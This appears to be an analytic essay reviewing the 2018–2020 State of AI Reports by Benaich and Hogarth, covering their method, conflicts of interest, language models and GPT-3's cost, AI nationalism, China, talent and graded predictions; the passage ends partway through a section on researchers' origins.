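# The State of AI Report, 2018 to 2020: what the first three editions said

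## Who made the report, and how

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck on artificial intelligence. Two London investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, published the first edition on 29 June 2018, the second on 28 June 2019 and the third on 1 October 2020. The decks cover AI research, the people who do it, the companies that sell AI and the governments that had begun to take an interest in it. In 2018 the field's best-known results still came from systems that recognised images or played games. By late 2020 much of the attention had moved to language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then write, translate, summarise or answer questions. The early editions are now useful mainly as a record, made at the time, of what two observers close to the industry thought important during this shift.

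Benaich studied at Williams College in the United States and took a PhD in cancer biology at Cambridge. By mid-2018 he was investing in machine learning companies through his new venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built a computer vision system to classify images of breast cancer biopsies for his master's project. He co-founded and ran Songkick, a concert service with 17 million users a month, then became an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018) put his investments at over 30 startups, and the *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) put them at more than 60. By 2020 he was also a visiting professor at University College London and chair of a quantum software company. Hogarth co-wrote the report until 2022 and later chaired a British government taskforce on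 AI safety. Benaich has been the sole author since 2023, according to his own reference page for the report.

The authors stated their purpose in nearly the same words in 2018 and 2020. They had compiled "the most interesting things we've seen" and hoped the deck would start an "informed conversation" about AI and its implications. Both editions open with their belief that AI will be "a force multiplier on technological progress".

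They took the format from Mary Meeker, an American venture capitalist who published a long slide deck called Internet Trends every year, and they thanked her for the inspiration at the end of their 2018 deck. Her 2018 edition had appeared a month before theirs. VentureBeat's *Mary Meeker* (2018) describes a deck that ranged from the spread of AI to the first year without growth in smartphone sales. Both decks focused heavily on China, which Meeker described as "focused and organized and gaining" on the United States. A slide in this kind of deck usually makes one claim in its headline and supports it with a chart or a few lines of text. The format can cover a lot of ground, but it leaves little room to explain where a number came from or how far to trust it.

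### Selection, review and grading

Benaich and Hogarth gave no rule for selecting material. They chose what had caught their attention over the previous year, and took most of their figures from other people. In 2018, for example, they took the number of AI researchers in the world from the Canadian company Element AI, public attitudes from surveys by the Pew Research Center and the Brookings Institution, and Google's share of conference papers from a count by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. So the number of slides on a subject reflects their interest in it, and only indirectly how much was happening in that area.

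Benaich and Hogarth named no outside reviewers in 2018, and some slips got through. One slide has Brookings conducting its survey in May 2018 and publishing it in May 2017. Hogarth and Benaich thanked nine reviewers in 2020, among them Karpathy, who then ran AI at the carmaker Tesla, and Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI. These were people well able to catch a technical mistake, though some of them worked for companies that the deck discusses. The authors did not describe what the reviewers had changed. (A small error survived here too: the closing slide gives the previous edition's date as 26 June 2019, two days early.)

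The table counts the slides in each edition, including the divider slide that opens each section.

| Edition | Research | Talent | Industry | Politics, China (2019 only), predictions, opening and closing slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50 | 14 | 39 | 53 | 156 |
| 2019 | 32 | 14 | 38 | 52 | 136 |
| 2020 | 53 | 19 | 48 | 57 | 177 |

China had its own section only in 2019. In the other two years it appeared mostly under politics, which took up 42 slides in 2018 and 41 in 2020 but changed greatly in content. In 2018, 29 of the politics slides dealt with public attitudes to automation, the American labour market, and remedies such as a basic income. In 2020 only two dealt with automation and jobs, and most of the section covered facial recognition, military AI, computer chips and rivalry between states. The research counts are also hard to compare across years, because 20 of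 the 50 research slides in 2018 were about chips, which had moved to the industry section by 2020.

Each deck ends with predictions for the next 12 months, which the authors grade in the following edition. They made eight in 2018, six in 2019 and eight in 2020. The 2020 scorecard lists each prediction with a grade ("Yes", "Sort of" or "No") and a line or two of evidence. Hogarth and Benaich wrote that the review was there "to keep us honest", and it gives readers a public list of the authors' mistakes, which most industry commentary lacks.

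The predictions are a limited test because the same two people wrote and marked them. Some predictions had a threshold, such as acquisitions worth more than $5 billion, but others depended on a phrase like "significant research breakthrough", which leaves the grader a lot of freedom. The two also gave no probabilities, so a safe guess that comes true counts for as much as a bold one. Benaich reports 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024. The hit rate was 75% for predictions about industry and 38% for those about geopolitics, which is a reason to be more cautious about what the early editions say about governments.

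### Transformers, pretraining and parameters

The research slides take some technical vocabulary for granted, and the language models of 2019 and 2020 make little sense without it.

A neural network is a very long calculation. It takes in numbers that stand for pixels or words, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The parameters are the numbers inside the network used in these multiplications and additions, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to more examples. With enough repetition, the calculation becomes useful.

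More parameters allow a network to capture more patterns but require more memory and computing. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each. The number of parameters is the usual, though rough, measure of a model's size. Hogarth and Benaich also describe a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters that uses only some of them for any one input, so it does not need proportionately more computing per word than GPT-3.

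The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is a way of arranging a neural network's calculations. Many earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, in which details from early in a long passage tended to fade. A transformer compares the words with one another directly. For example, to work out who "her" refers to in "The nurse told the patient that her shift was over," the network scores each word in the sentence, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the words' numerical descriptions in those proportions. If training has gone well, "nurse" receives a large weight and "patient" a small one. The network does this for every word and repeats the process in each successive layer.

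Modern chips can make many of these comparisons at the same time, which is a large part of why very big models became practical. But doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The method is not specific to language. Hogarth and Benaich show GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier text model, completing half-finished pictures after training on images laid out as a sequence of pixels.

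Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of data. Nobody has to label text for this stage, because the correct answers are words already in the text. Google trained its model BERT by hiding words and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. OpenAI trained the GPT models to predict the next word from the words before it. A developer can then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it a little further on a much smaller set of examples for a specific job.

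This is a form of transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task to help it learn another with less data. Benaich and Hogarth opened their 2018 research section with a medical example. Researchers took a Google network that had learned to recognise everyday objects, trained it further on 129,450 clinical images of skin disease, and found that it outperformed 21 Stanford dermatologists at judging which lesions were dangerous. GPT-3 could often perform a new task without extra training. In few-shot learning, a user writes a handful of examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters.

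### The authors' investments

The main weakness of the report's method is that both authors stood to gain if AI companies did well and had invested in some of the companies they chose to write about. At least eleven slides in the 2020 deck name and describe a company in which Hogarth, Benaich or Air Street held a stake, and eight of these are among the 48 slides of the industry section. On two of the eleven, a small company in Benaich's portfolio comes out ahead of a very large one.

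PolyAI is a London company that makes software for spoken and written conversation. Hogarth and Benaich compare its language model, ConveRT, with BERT and two others on a test in which the model has to pick the right reply from 100 candidates. ConveRT scored 68.2% and BERT 24.0%, although ConveRT is less than a twentieth of BERT's size. They conclude that BERT is "far from a silver bullet" for every language task. That conclusion is fair and modest, but the test favoured PolyAI, which had built ConveRT to rank replies, whereas Google had built BERT as a general-purpose model. On a later slide, Hogarth and Benaich report that PolyAI's telephone assistant succeeded in over 90% of its conversations with restaurant customers, but they don't define success or name anyone outside the company who had checked the figure.

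The Graphcore slide is harder to defend. Graphcore, a chip designer in Bristol, was trying to compete with Nvidia, whose graphics processors were the standard hardware for training AI. Hogarth and Benaich repeat a reported result in which Graphcore's machines trained an image classification model 16 times faster than an Nvidia system. From this they calculate a 12-fold cost advantage, with eight Graphcore machines at $259,600 against $3 million for the sixteen Nvidia systems supposedly needed to match them. The arithmetic is roughly right, but the comparison rests on a single image model, in a year when they called language the hottest area of AI, and it assumes that customers would get the reported speed. They did warn that the figure left out the cost of moving to unfamiliar hardware and learning its tools, which may have been decisive for many buyers. On the neighbouring slides they compare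 Google's and Nvidia's new chips only with each company's own previous model, so only Graphcore gets a price comparison with a rival. Graphcore struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank bought it in 2024.

Hogarth and Benaich did disclose all this. Each deck lists their conflicts of interest. The 2018 list has ten startups and eight public companies, including Nvidia, whose tenfold rise in value over three years was the subject of a slide in the same deck. The 2020 list separates Hogarth's holdings from those of Benaich and Air Street, and includes both PolyAI and Graphcore. Hogarth and Benaich also stated at the start of the 2020 deck that it included material from companies and research groups they had invited to contribute.

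The 2020 list of investments helps only readers who reach slide 175, because the PolyAI comparison on slide 23 and the Graphcore one on slide 108 don't mention the shareholdings. The statement also refers to investments in public companies but names none, so a reader cannot tell whether the authors still had a stake in Nvidia. Among the invited material, some industry slides read like a sales brochure, and their text does not identify who supplied the claims. One, for example, credits a marketing product with raising its customers' revenue by 40% on average. Benaich now describes the report as independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, which is a narrower kind of independence than having no stake in the companies it covers.

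The conflicts of interest extend to the scorecard. In 2020 the authors marked "Yes" for a prediction that new language-processing companies would raise $100 million. As evidence, they listed eleven companies that had raised $720 million between them. Hogarth had invested in two of these, Chorus.ai and ComplyAdvantage, but the other nine had raised $625 million, so leaving out his two would not have changed the result.

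## The 2018 and 2019 editions: language models arrive, and governments take an interest

### Images, chips and games in 2018

In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth presented transfer learning as a step towards more general AI. They illustrated it with a computer vision study of skin disease, and much of the rest of the research section also came from vision. After the slides on chips, they covered video, games, biased models and ways of fooling image classifiers. The words "transformer" and "language model" do not appear in the text of the deck, although the transformer had been introduced a year earlier.

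Language appears, but as an illustration of other topics. A slide about stereotypes includes Google Translate because it swapped the gender of pronouns when a sentence was translated from English into Turkish and back. Google's phone keyboard is an example of federated learning, in which each phone trains a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The keyboard's word predictor is a small language model, but Benaich and Hogarth were interested in the privacy of the data.

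Timing partly explains the omission. OpenAI released the first GPT model less than three weeks before the report came out, and BERT followed four months after the report. But two other language systems, ULMFiT and ELMo, had appeared early in 2018, and both applied the idea the report opens with. The report chose the right method but illustrated it with examples from the field where it was already well established.

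The slides on chips have held up better. With larger datasets, larger models perform better, but they need more computing. The slides showed a 300,000-fold increase in the computing used for leading systems between AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. They also described a loop in which better performance brings in money and user data, which are then used to build a bigger model. Later language models followed this pattern closely.

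Benaich and Hogarth were least cautious about video. They argued that a model that can tell when someone in a clip is only pretending to drop an object should have "internalised common sense about the world". A few correctly captioned clips are weak evidence for that, since a network can often get the caption right from superficial cues such as the movement of a hand. One of the three video collections they featured came from TwentyBN, a startup they listed among their conflicts of interest.

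The game-playing systems all used reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, uses one neural network to estimate both the best move and the chance of winning from a board position. The program learns without human games by playing against itself, searching ahead from each position to improve on the network's first estimates. It then trains the network on the improved moves and the final results, and repeats the process. The slide gives AlphaZero's training time as 40 days, which is actually the figure for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI Five, a team of five networks, also learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Dota 2 is harder in some respects because players see only part of the map and have to cooperate.

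### The "ImageNet moment" for language

The second edition, *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019), still put reinforcement learning first. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten a leading professional at the strategy game StarCraft II, and Benaich and Hogarth estimated that its computing cost $26 million. OpenAI Five had won two games against the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. The public games are better evidence than the match against the champions because more than 15,000 players could look for weaknesses, though OpenAI had restricted the game to a small selection of its characters.

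The larger change was in language, where Benaich and Hogarth described an "ImageNet moment". Researchers had trained vision networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before adapting them to other tasks. They now pretrained language models on ordinary text for the same purpose.

They gave four examples. ULMFiT learned from Wikipedia articles, and developers could then fine-tune it for a job such as sorting film reviews. ELMo represented each word with numbers that depended on the sentence, so "bank" had different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Both used older networks that read text in sequence. BERT and GPT-2 used the transformer. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, could also write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose.

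The 2019 report measured progress with GLUE, a set of nine language tests with a single average score. In one test, a model judges whether a sentence follows from another, and in a second, whether two questions mean the same thing. The best score rose from 69 to 88 in 13 months, passing the human score of 87. This was very fast progress, but it didn't mean that the models understood language as well as people do. The human score came from paid online workers who had seen only a few examples of each task, and a model could gain points from regularities in the test questions. GLUE's creators had already announced a harder replacement when the report appeared.

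### Scarce researchers and large employers

The 2018 talent slides show how small the field seemed at the time. Element AI had estimated that the world had 22,000 AI researchers and engineers with doctorates, and 5,000 high-level researchers. In an essay published the same month, Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people could contribute to the leading edge and 70,000 could understand their work well enough to commercialise it. The estimates range from 700 to 70,000 mostly because they use different definitions, so none is a good guide to how severe the shortage was.

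Google was the largest employer of this group, but one of the supporting figures is inaccurate. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that 6.3% of the papers at ICML 2017 had an author from Google or DeepMind. Google (2017) listed 38 of its own papers at that conference, and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2017 Venue Overview* counts 434 accepted papers, so Google alone had about 8.8%. Karpathy, who made the original count, may have divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which would produce a lower number. Even so, 6.3% understates the share of papers with an author from either laboratory. In Paper Copilot's ranking of authors' affiliations, Google and DeepMind take the first two places, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University.

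Google's share of NeurIPS papers stayed near 5.6% between 2017 and 2018, according to figures in the 2019 edition. The number of papers with a first author from Google rose from 38 to 57, but the conference also grew by about half, from roughly 680 accepted papers to 1,010. Google kept its lead in a fast-growing field, which is impressive but does not show that research became more concentrated.

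Pay is a clearer sign that AI specialists were scarce. In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth quoted press reports that OpenAI had paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, and that typical specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. DeepMind's staff costs came to $345,000 per employee. In 2019 they reported pay approaching $1 million for senior engineers at large technology companies, and compared it with the $1.47 an hour that some people earned for labelling data. Labelling work, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians to train a vision system, needed no scarce qualification.

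Women made up 17% of those attending NeurIPS in 2017, up from 13% two years earlier. According to the technology site Sifted, the 2019 edition reported that 80% of AI professors were men. It also described Britain, Switzerland and Canada as "platform countries", which import many foreign researchers and lose many of those they train.

The 2018 edition's industry slides mostly list uses for AI, from drug discovery and cancer scans to warehouses and crop-picking robots. They explain why each market might want AI but give few results from customers. Sifted gives the 2019 edition's figure for venture capital investment in AI startups as more than $27 billion in a year, up 80%. Larger companies bought many of the most promising startups, and the report counted 60 that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had acquired since 2010. A government may see such a sale as the loss of a national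 asset, even if investors may consider it a success.

### Hogarth's argument about AI nationalism

In June 2018, Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that rapid progress in machine learning would lead states to treat AI companies, researchers and chips as national assets. He expected AI to unsettle relations between countries by creating vast businesses while destroying millions of jobs, by providing new weapons and means of cyberattack, and eventually by speeding up science. He thought the effect on science might matter most, because a country that led in AI could also be the first to build, say, a working fusion reactor.

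Governments would then compete, which would speed up the technology. Hogarth listed nine things a state could do, roughly from the most to the least common. They range from funding research and setting standards, through investing in companies and buying from them, to blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships, and finally to nationalisation. He expected states to use the less common measures much more over the next few years.

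He thought countries other than the United States and China faced a particular difficulty because they had no leading AI company. The profits from automation would go to foreign firms that paid them little tax, while their workers bore the losses. His main example was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. He accepted that Google had been an excellent owner and that DeepMind would have struggled to raise enough money alone. But he believed Britain would be better off with an independent DeepMind, and asked whether the government should buy it back.

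Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good under an international non-profit body, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN", and did not present nationalism as a good outcome. In the meantime he favoured a defensive "AI Patriotism" for smaller countries, which would give them a say when the international rules were written. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he gives little reason to think that more competitors would help cooperation. If national competition speeds up a dangerous race, they could just as easily make cooperation harder.

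Some of his evidence is also shaky. He gives the size of China's main chip fund as about $140 billion in one place and $21.9 billion at its launch in another, without explaining the gap. He treats the American veto on the $117 billion takeover of the chip company Qualcomm as part of the conflict with China, although the bidder, Broadcom, had its headquarters in Singapore. American officials did worry that the takeover would weaken Qualcomm and let China's Huawei dominate the field. He also predicted that the United States would not bring antitrust cases against Google or Amazon, because it needed them against China, but it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

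The central prediction did better. Britain passed a law in 2021 that lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. The phrase spread quickly, and the New Statesman (2019) used it in an article on great-power rivalry. Critics objected to the idea of a race. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats "arms race" rhetoric as the main expression of AI nationalism because the rhetoric presents AI as a contest that only one country can win. Hogarth had said he used the term mostly figuratively and pointed to the many investments between American and Chinese companies, but he still thought national interests would win out.

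### National plans and chips in the 2018 slides

In the 2018 slides on jobs, Benaich and Hogarth presented arguments that machine learning would create more work than it destroyed and that this time would be different, without choosing between them. American unemployment was at a 17-year low. Wages had lagged, but they listed other possible causes, including offshoring and weaker unions. They also surveyed trials of a basic income, such as Finland's payment of €560 a month to 2,000 people.

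Only eleven slides dealt with competition between states, but they follow Hogarth's essay closely. Five of them summarise national or regional plans.

| Plan | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | $2.1 billion for an AI park in Beijing | World leadership and a $150 billion industry by 2030 |
| South Korea, 2016 and May 2018 | $2 billion through 2022 | A place in the world's top four by 2022, with six new institutes |
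| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion over five years | "European sovereignty" in AI, with wider access to public data |
| European Commission, April 2018 | €1.5 billion through 2020, and a call for €20 billion in all | Ethical guidelines and new rules on public data |
| United Kingdom, April 2018 | £603 million, plus £300 million from companies | 1,000 publicly funded doctorates and 8,000 computer science teachers by 2025 |

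The sums are hard to compare because they cover different periods and mix public with private money. They were small compared with corporate spending. Hogarth cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. Governments had so far mostly announced intentions, and he expected their budgets to grow enormously once they understood what was at stake.

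Governments had already begun to act on chips. The United States was making more use of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds. Benaich and Hogarth reported that CFIUS had helped to block two important chip takeovers within a year. They explained that China was importing $260 billion of semiconductors a year and had only a small chip industry of its own, so it had been trying to buy foreign chip companies.

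The import figure is an imperfect measure of how much Chinese AI depends on foreign chips, because it covers chips of every kind, including those that Chinese factories put into phones and computers and then export. But the dependence was real, and the State of AI Report was right to single it out. The report judged that the United States led China on almost every measure except data, and a country cannot make up for missing chips by collecting more data.

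### China's own section in 2019

Surveillance was the most visible use of AI in the 2019 edition's China section. In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth had counted 170 million surveillance cameras in the country and expected 400 million within three years, but had treated them mainly as a market for computer vision companies. In 2019 they also covered the state's surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in the north-western region of Xinjiang.

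Benaich and Hogarth were careful about China's research. Chinese papers were drawing more citations and closing the gap with American ones, which is a better sign of quality than the number of papers. But Benaich and Hogarth warned against counting patents, and reported that owners had abandoned 91% of Chinese design patents and 61% of utility model patents by the time these were five years old. An owner must pay to keep a patent in force, so a high rate of abandonment suggests that many had little commercial value. The figures support the warning but are weak evidence about AI, because a design patent protects a product's appearance and a utility model covers a modest technical improvement after only a light examination. Neither figure includes invention patents, the category most likely to cover an important advance in machine learning.

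China still imported far more semiconductors than it exported, and the United States was considering how to use that dependence. The 2019 edition covers the American proposal for new export controls. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had asked for comments on restricting "emerging technologies", including neural networks, computer vision, language processing and AI chips. Most of these would have been very difficult to control because researchers published their methods openly, often with the code. Chips, which are physical goods that only a few companies can make, became the main target when the United States imposed much stricter controls in 2022.

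Benaich and Hogarth also found governments with less confrontational aims. Finland, for example, planned to teach the basic ideas of AI to 1% of its population. A small country could do this without a chip factory or a leading laboratory, though the plan would not have addressed Hogarth's worry about where the profits went.

### The predictions of 2018 and 2019

The grades below come from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a page that lists every verdict since the first edition. A "partial" grade corresponds to "Sort of" in the 2020 scorecard.

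| Edition | Prediction for the next 12 months | Grade | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A laboratory in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese teams won a video recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes |
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough at StarCraft | Hit | AlphaStar beat a top player 5–0 |
| 2018 | Deep learning stays dominant, with no major alternative | Partial | "Not entirely clear how to evaluate this" |
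| 2018 | The first drug discovered with machine learning does well in trials | Miss | Did not happen |
| 2018 | American and Chinese technology companies buy European machine learning companies for over $5 billion in total | Miss | Did not happen |
| 2018 | A government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, blocks an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company | Miss | Did not happen |
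| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | Did not happen |
| 2018 | A major research institution "goes dark" for geopolitical reasons | Hit | Two organisations withheld work |
| 2019 | New language-processing startups raise over $100 million | Hit | Several companies raised well over that amount |
| 2019 | No self-driving company drives more than 15 million miles in 2019 | Hit | Waymo, the highest listed, drove 1.45 million |
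| 2019 | A large company outside the biggest technology firms adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | Hit | Drug companies including GSK and Novartis joined a shared project |
| 2019 | Universities set up undergraduate degrees in AI | Hit | Carnegie Mellon and others did so |
| 2019 | Google has a breakthrough in quantum hardware, and at least five quantum machine learning startups follow | Partial | The breakthrough came, but only about four startups |
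| 2019 | A major AI company substantially changes its governance | Miss | "Business as usual" |

Of the eight predictions made in 2018, three were right, one was partly right and four were wrong. Of the six made in 2019, four were right, one was partly right and one was wrong. Much of the improvement came from the choice of subjects. Three of the four wrong predictions in 2018 were about takeovers and trade, the subjects of Hogarth's essay. None of the 2019 predictions was about what a government would do, although that year's edition gave China its own section.

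The chip prediction did not come true within its one-year limit. State of AI Report (2026) counts it among the misses that were early rather than wrong, because chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. That description is fair, but a reader who had acted on the forecast in 2018 would still have been mistaken.

Some of the predictions counted as correct were judged generously. The video recognition contest took place at a computer vision conference that ended on 22 June 2018, a week before the authors published the prediction it was supposed to confirm. Training an image model in four minutes was impressive engineering, but it's doubtful that most researchers would have called it a breakthrough. Carnegie Mellon had announced its AI degree in May 2018, a year before the prediction about degrees, so newer courses elsewhere are better evidence. The self-driving figures cover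 only California, where companies must report their test mileage. Waymo also drove in other states, though probably not enough to reach 15 million miles.

In the 2019 edition, Benaich and Hogarth made a correct prediction about how much money language startups would raise, but no forecast about the models themselves. Eleven months after that edition, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

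## The 2020 edition: GPT-3, the cost of scale, and the contest over researchers and chips

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 came out four months before the third edition, and language models moved near the front of the research section. Hogarth and Benaich titled one slide "Welcome to the Billion Parameter club". In two years the largest models had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and GPT-3 was ten times larger than that.

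The case for building bigger models rested on scaling laws, which OpenAI researchers had measured in early 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve called a power law as they added parameters, text and computing. Each tenfold increase in computing removed roughly a tenth of the remaining error. Hogarth and Benaich correctly concluded that computing has to grow much faster than performance. Developers could also use the curve to estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying for it, but not which new tasks it could do.

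In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On a general-knowledge quiz, its score rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-3 did little better than guessing.

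The 2020 deck used a broader test from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), for which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 averaged 43.9%. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. GPT-3's results ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is no better than guessing. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with the average gap between the two reaching as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects.

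Hogarth and Benaich reported the uneven scores fairly but wrote that GPT-3 beat chance by "over 20 percentage points", when the margin was 19. They also left out UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other sets of questions. It scored 48.9%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that models like GPT-3 "obviate the need for task-specific fine-tuning". The three smaller versions of GPT-3 in the test scored no better than chance, so size did matter. Leading models passed 90% on this test in 2024.

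### What GPT-3 cost

Hogarth and Benaich gave a rule of thumb that training costs about $1 per 1,000 parameters, which comes to $175 million for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. On the same slide, they wrote that GPT-3 could have cost "tens of millions" and that experts thought $10 million likely, but they did not explain the difference.

The rule probably comes from *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) by Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, of the Israeli company AI21 Labs. They estimated that a single training run of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, cost well above $1.3 million. The whole project, with two or three full runs and hundreds of smaller ones, may have cost $10 million. That is about $1 per 1,000 parameters for the project, but about 12 cents for one run. The experts' $10 million estimate for GPT-3 was probably for a single run.

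The rule also ignores the amount of text. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Brown and colleagues therefore count six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

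GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters as T5 but needed only about 9.5 times as much computing, because T5 trained on more than three times as much text, though it used only half its parameters for each token. Multiplying T5's $1.3 million by 9.5 gives about $12 million for one run of GPT-3, close to the experts' figure. The estimate is rough because the T5 figure was a minimum at list prices and OpenAI used different chips. The cloud company Lambda arrived at $4.6 million by assuming very cheap chip rental. If trial runs raised OpenAI's costs by the same proportion as they may have raised Google's, the whole project would have cost nearly $100 million.

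A rule based only on parameter count can fail badly. Figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) imply that Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, took 1.8 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, with well under half the parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at $1 per 1,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.33 × 10²³ | $11 million |
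| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | $175 million |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,340 billion | 5.63 × 10²³ | $70 million |

The expense was already affecting research. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they dropped several tests from the paper.

### Rising budgets and falling costs

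Hogarth and Benaich warned that AI was "rapidly approaching outrageous computational, economic, and environmental costs" for smaller and smaller improvements. For example, they wrote that without major breakthroughs, cutting the error rate for image recognition on ImageNet from 11.5% to 1% would cost over one hundred billion billion dollars.

The figure matches a projection in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, who examined 1,058 papers to see how much computing accompanied each improvement in accuracy. They extended the trend far beyond the data, and the projected cost depends heavily on which trend they used. The $10²⁰ projection implies that computing grows with roughly the thirteenth power of performance. Their more precise measure of computing gave the ninth power, which would lower the cost to a few thousand trillion dollars. An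 alternative curve that fitted the data about as well gave $10¹¹². Thompson and colleagues wanted to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums. A slide that gives only the dollar figure omits this point.

Three slides later, Hogarth and Benaich reported that the computing needed for a fixed result on ImageNet had halved every 16 months since 2012. The figure came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network, with 44 times less computing. Better chips made this cheaper still. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that better methods double the value of a given amount of computing every nine months, with a plausible range of under four months to over two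 years.

Both slides can be right because AlexNet's accuracy is a fixed target, while the leading laboratories keep trying to exceed their earlier results. Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching a 5% error rate would take 100,000 times as much computing as reaching 11.5%. If better methods halved the computing required every 16 months, they would take about 22 years to offset that increase on their own. A laboratory that wants the result sooner has to spend more, even as the cost of matching earlier results falls.

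Language models have since followed this pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million, some 40 times the $12 million estimate for GPT-3. Karpathy reported in early 2026 that he could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019.

On ImageNet, the best error rate had fallen only to about 9% by the 2021 edition, and it has improved little since. The 1% target was probably a poor choice. Researchers later estimated that about 6% of the labels on the standard test images are wrong, so a model would have to reproduce many of those mistakes to reach 1%. The warning about budgets was right, but the expectation of little in return was wrong, at least for language models.

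### Closed code and departing professors

The cost of large models and the scarcity of public code were both reasons to worry that a few companies would control AI research. Hogarth and Benaich reported that only 15% of papers published their code, with little improvement since 2016. The figure probably comes from Papers With Code, a website that matched papers to public code and had its own slide in the report. The site can miss code posted elsewhere, so 15% may be too low. Academic groups published code more often than companies did, and OpenAI and DeepMind kept some of theirs private. Even with the code for GPT-3, few universities could have afforded to train it again.

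Google, DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft also hired 52 tenured or tenure-track AI professors from American universities between 2004 and 2018. The number of AI professors leaving for industry each year rose from none in 2004 to 41 in 2018. These counts include people who kept a university post alongside a company job, so some may have continued teaching.

The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, then at the University of Rochester, had collected the data to find out whether the departures affected students. They compared departures at 69 American universities with the number of AI companies their graduates founded. When tenured AI professors had left four to six years before a class graduated, its members were 4% less likely to start an AI company. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, perhaps because those students had already taken the professors' courses.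 The departures also had no significant link with the number of companies graduates founded outside AI, which makes a general decline at the university a less likely explanation.

The evidence is suggestive, but the professors did not leave at random. Companies that wanted a university's AI professors may also have wanted its AI students, and a student with an offer of a well-paid job has less reason to start a company. Gofman and Jin checked for other changes in the universities and their cities and thought these were unlikely to explain the result. The 4% fall is also small, and start-ups are only one measure of what a university loses.

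### Where the researchers came from

American institutions dominated the conferences, and Google, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Microsoft Research had the most papers at NeurIPS in 2019. But many of the researchers behind the American papers had grown up elsewhere. Hogarth and Benaich reported that 29% of the conference's authors had taken their first degree in China, and that 54% of them had then moved to the United States.

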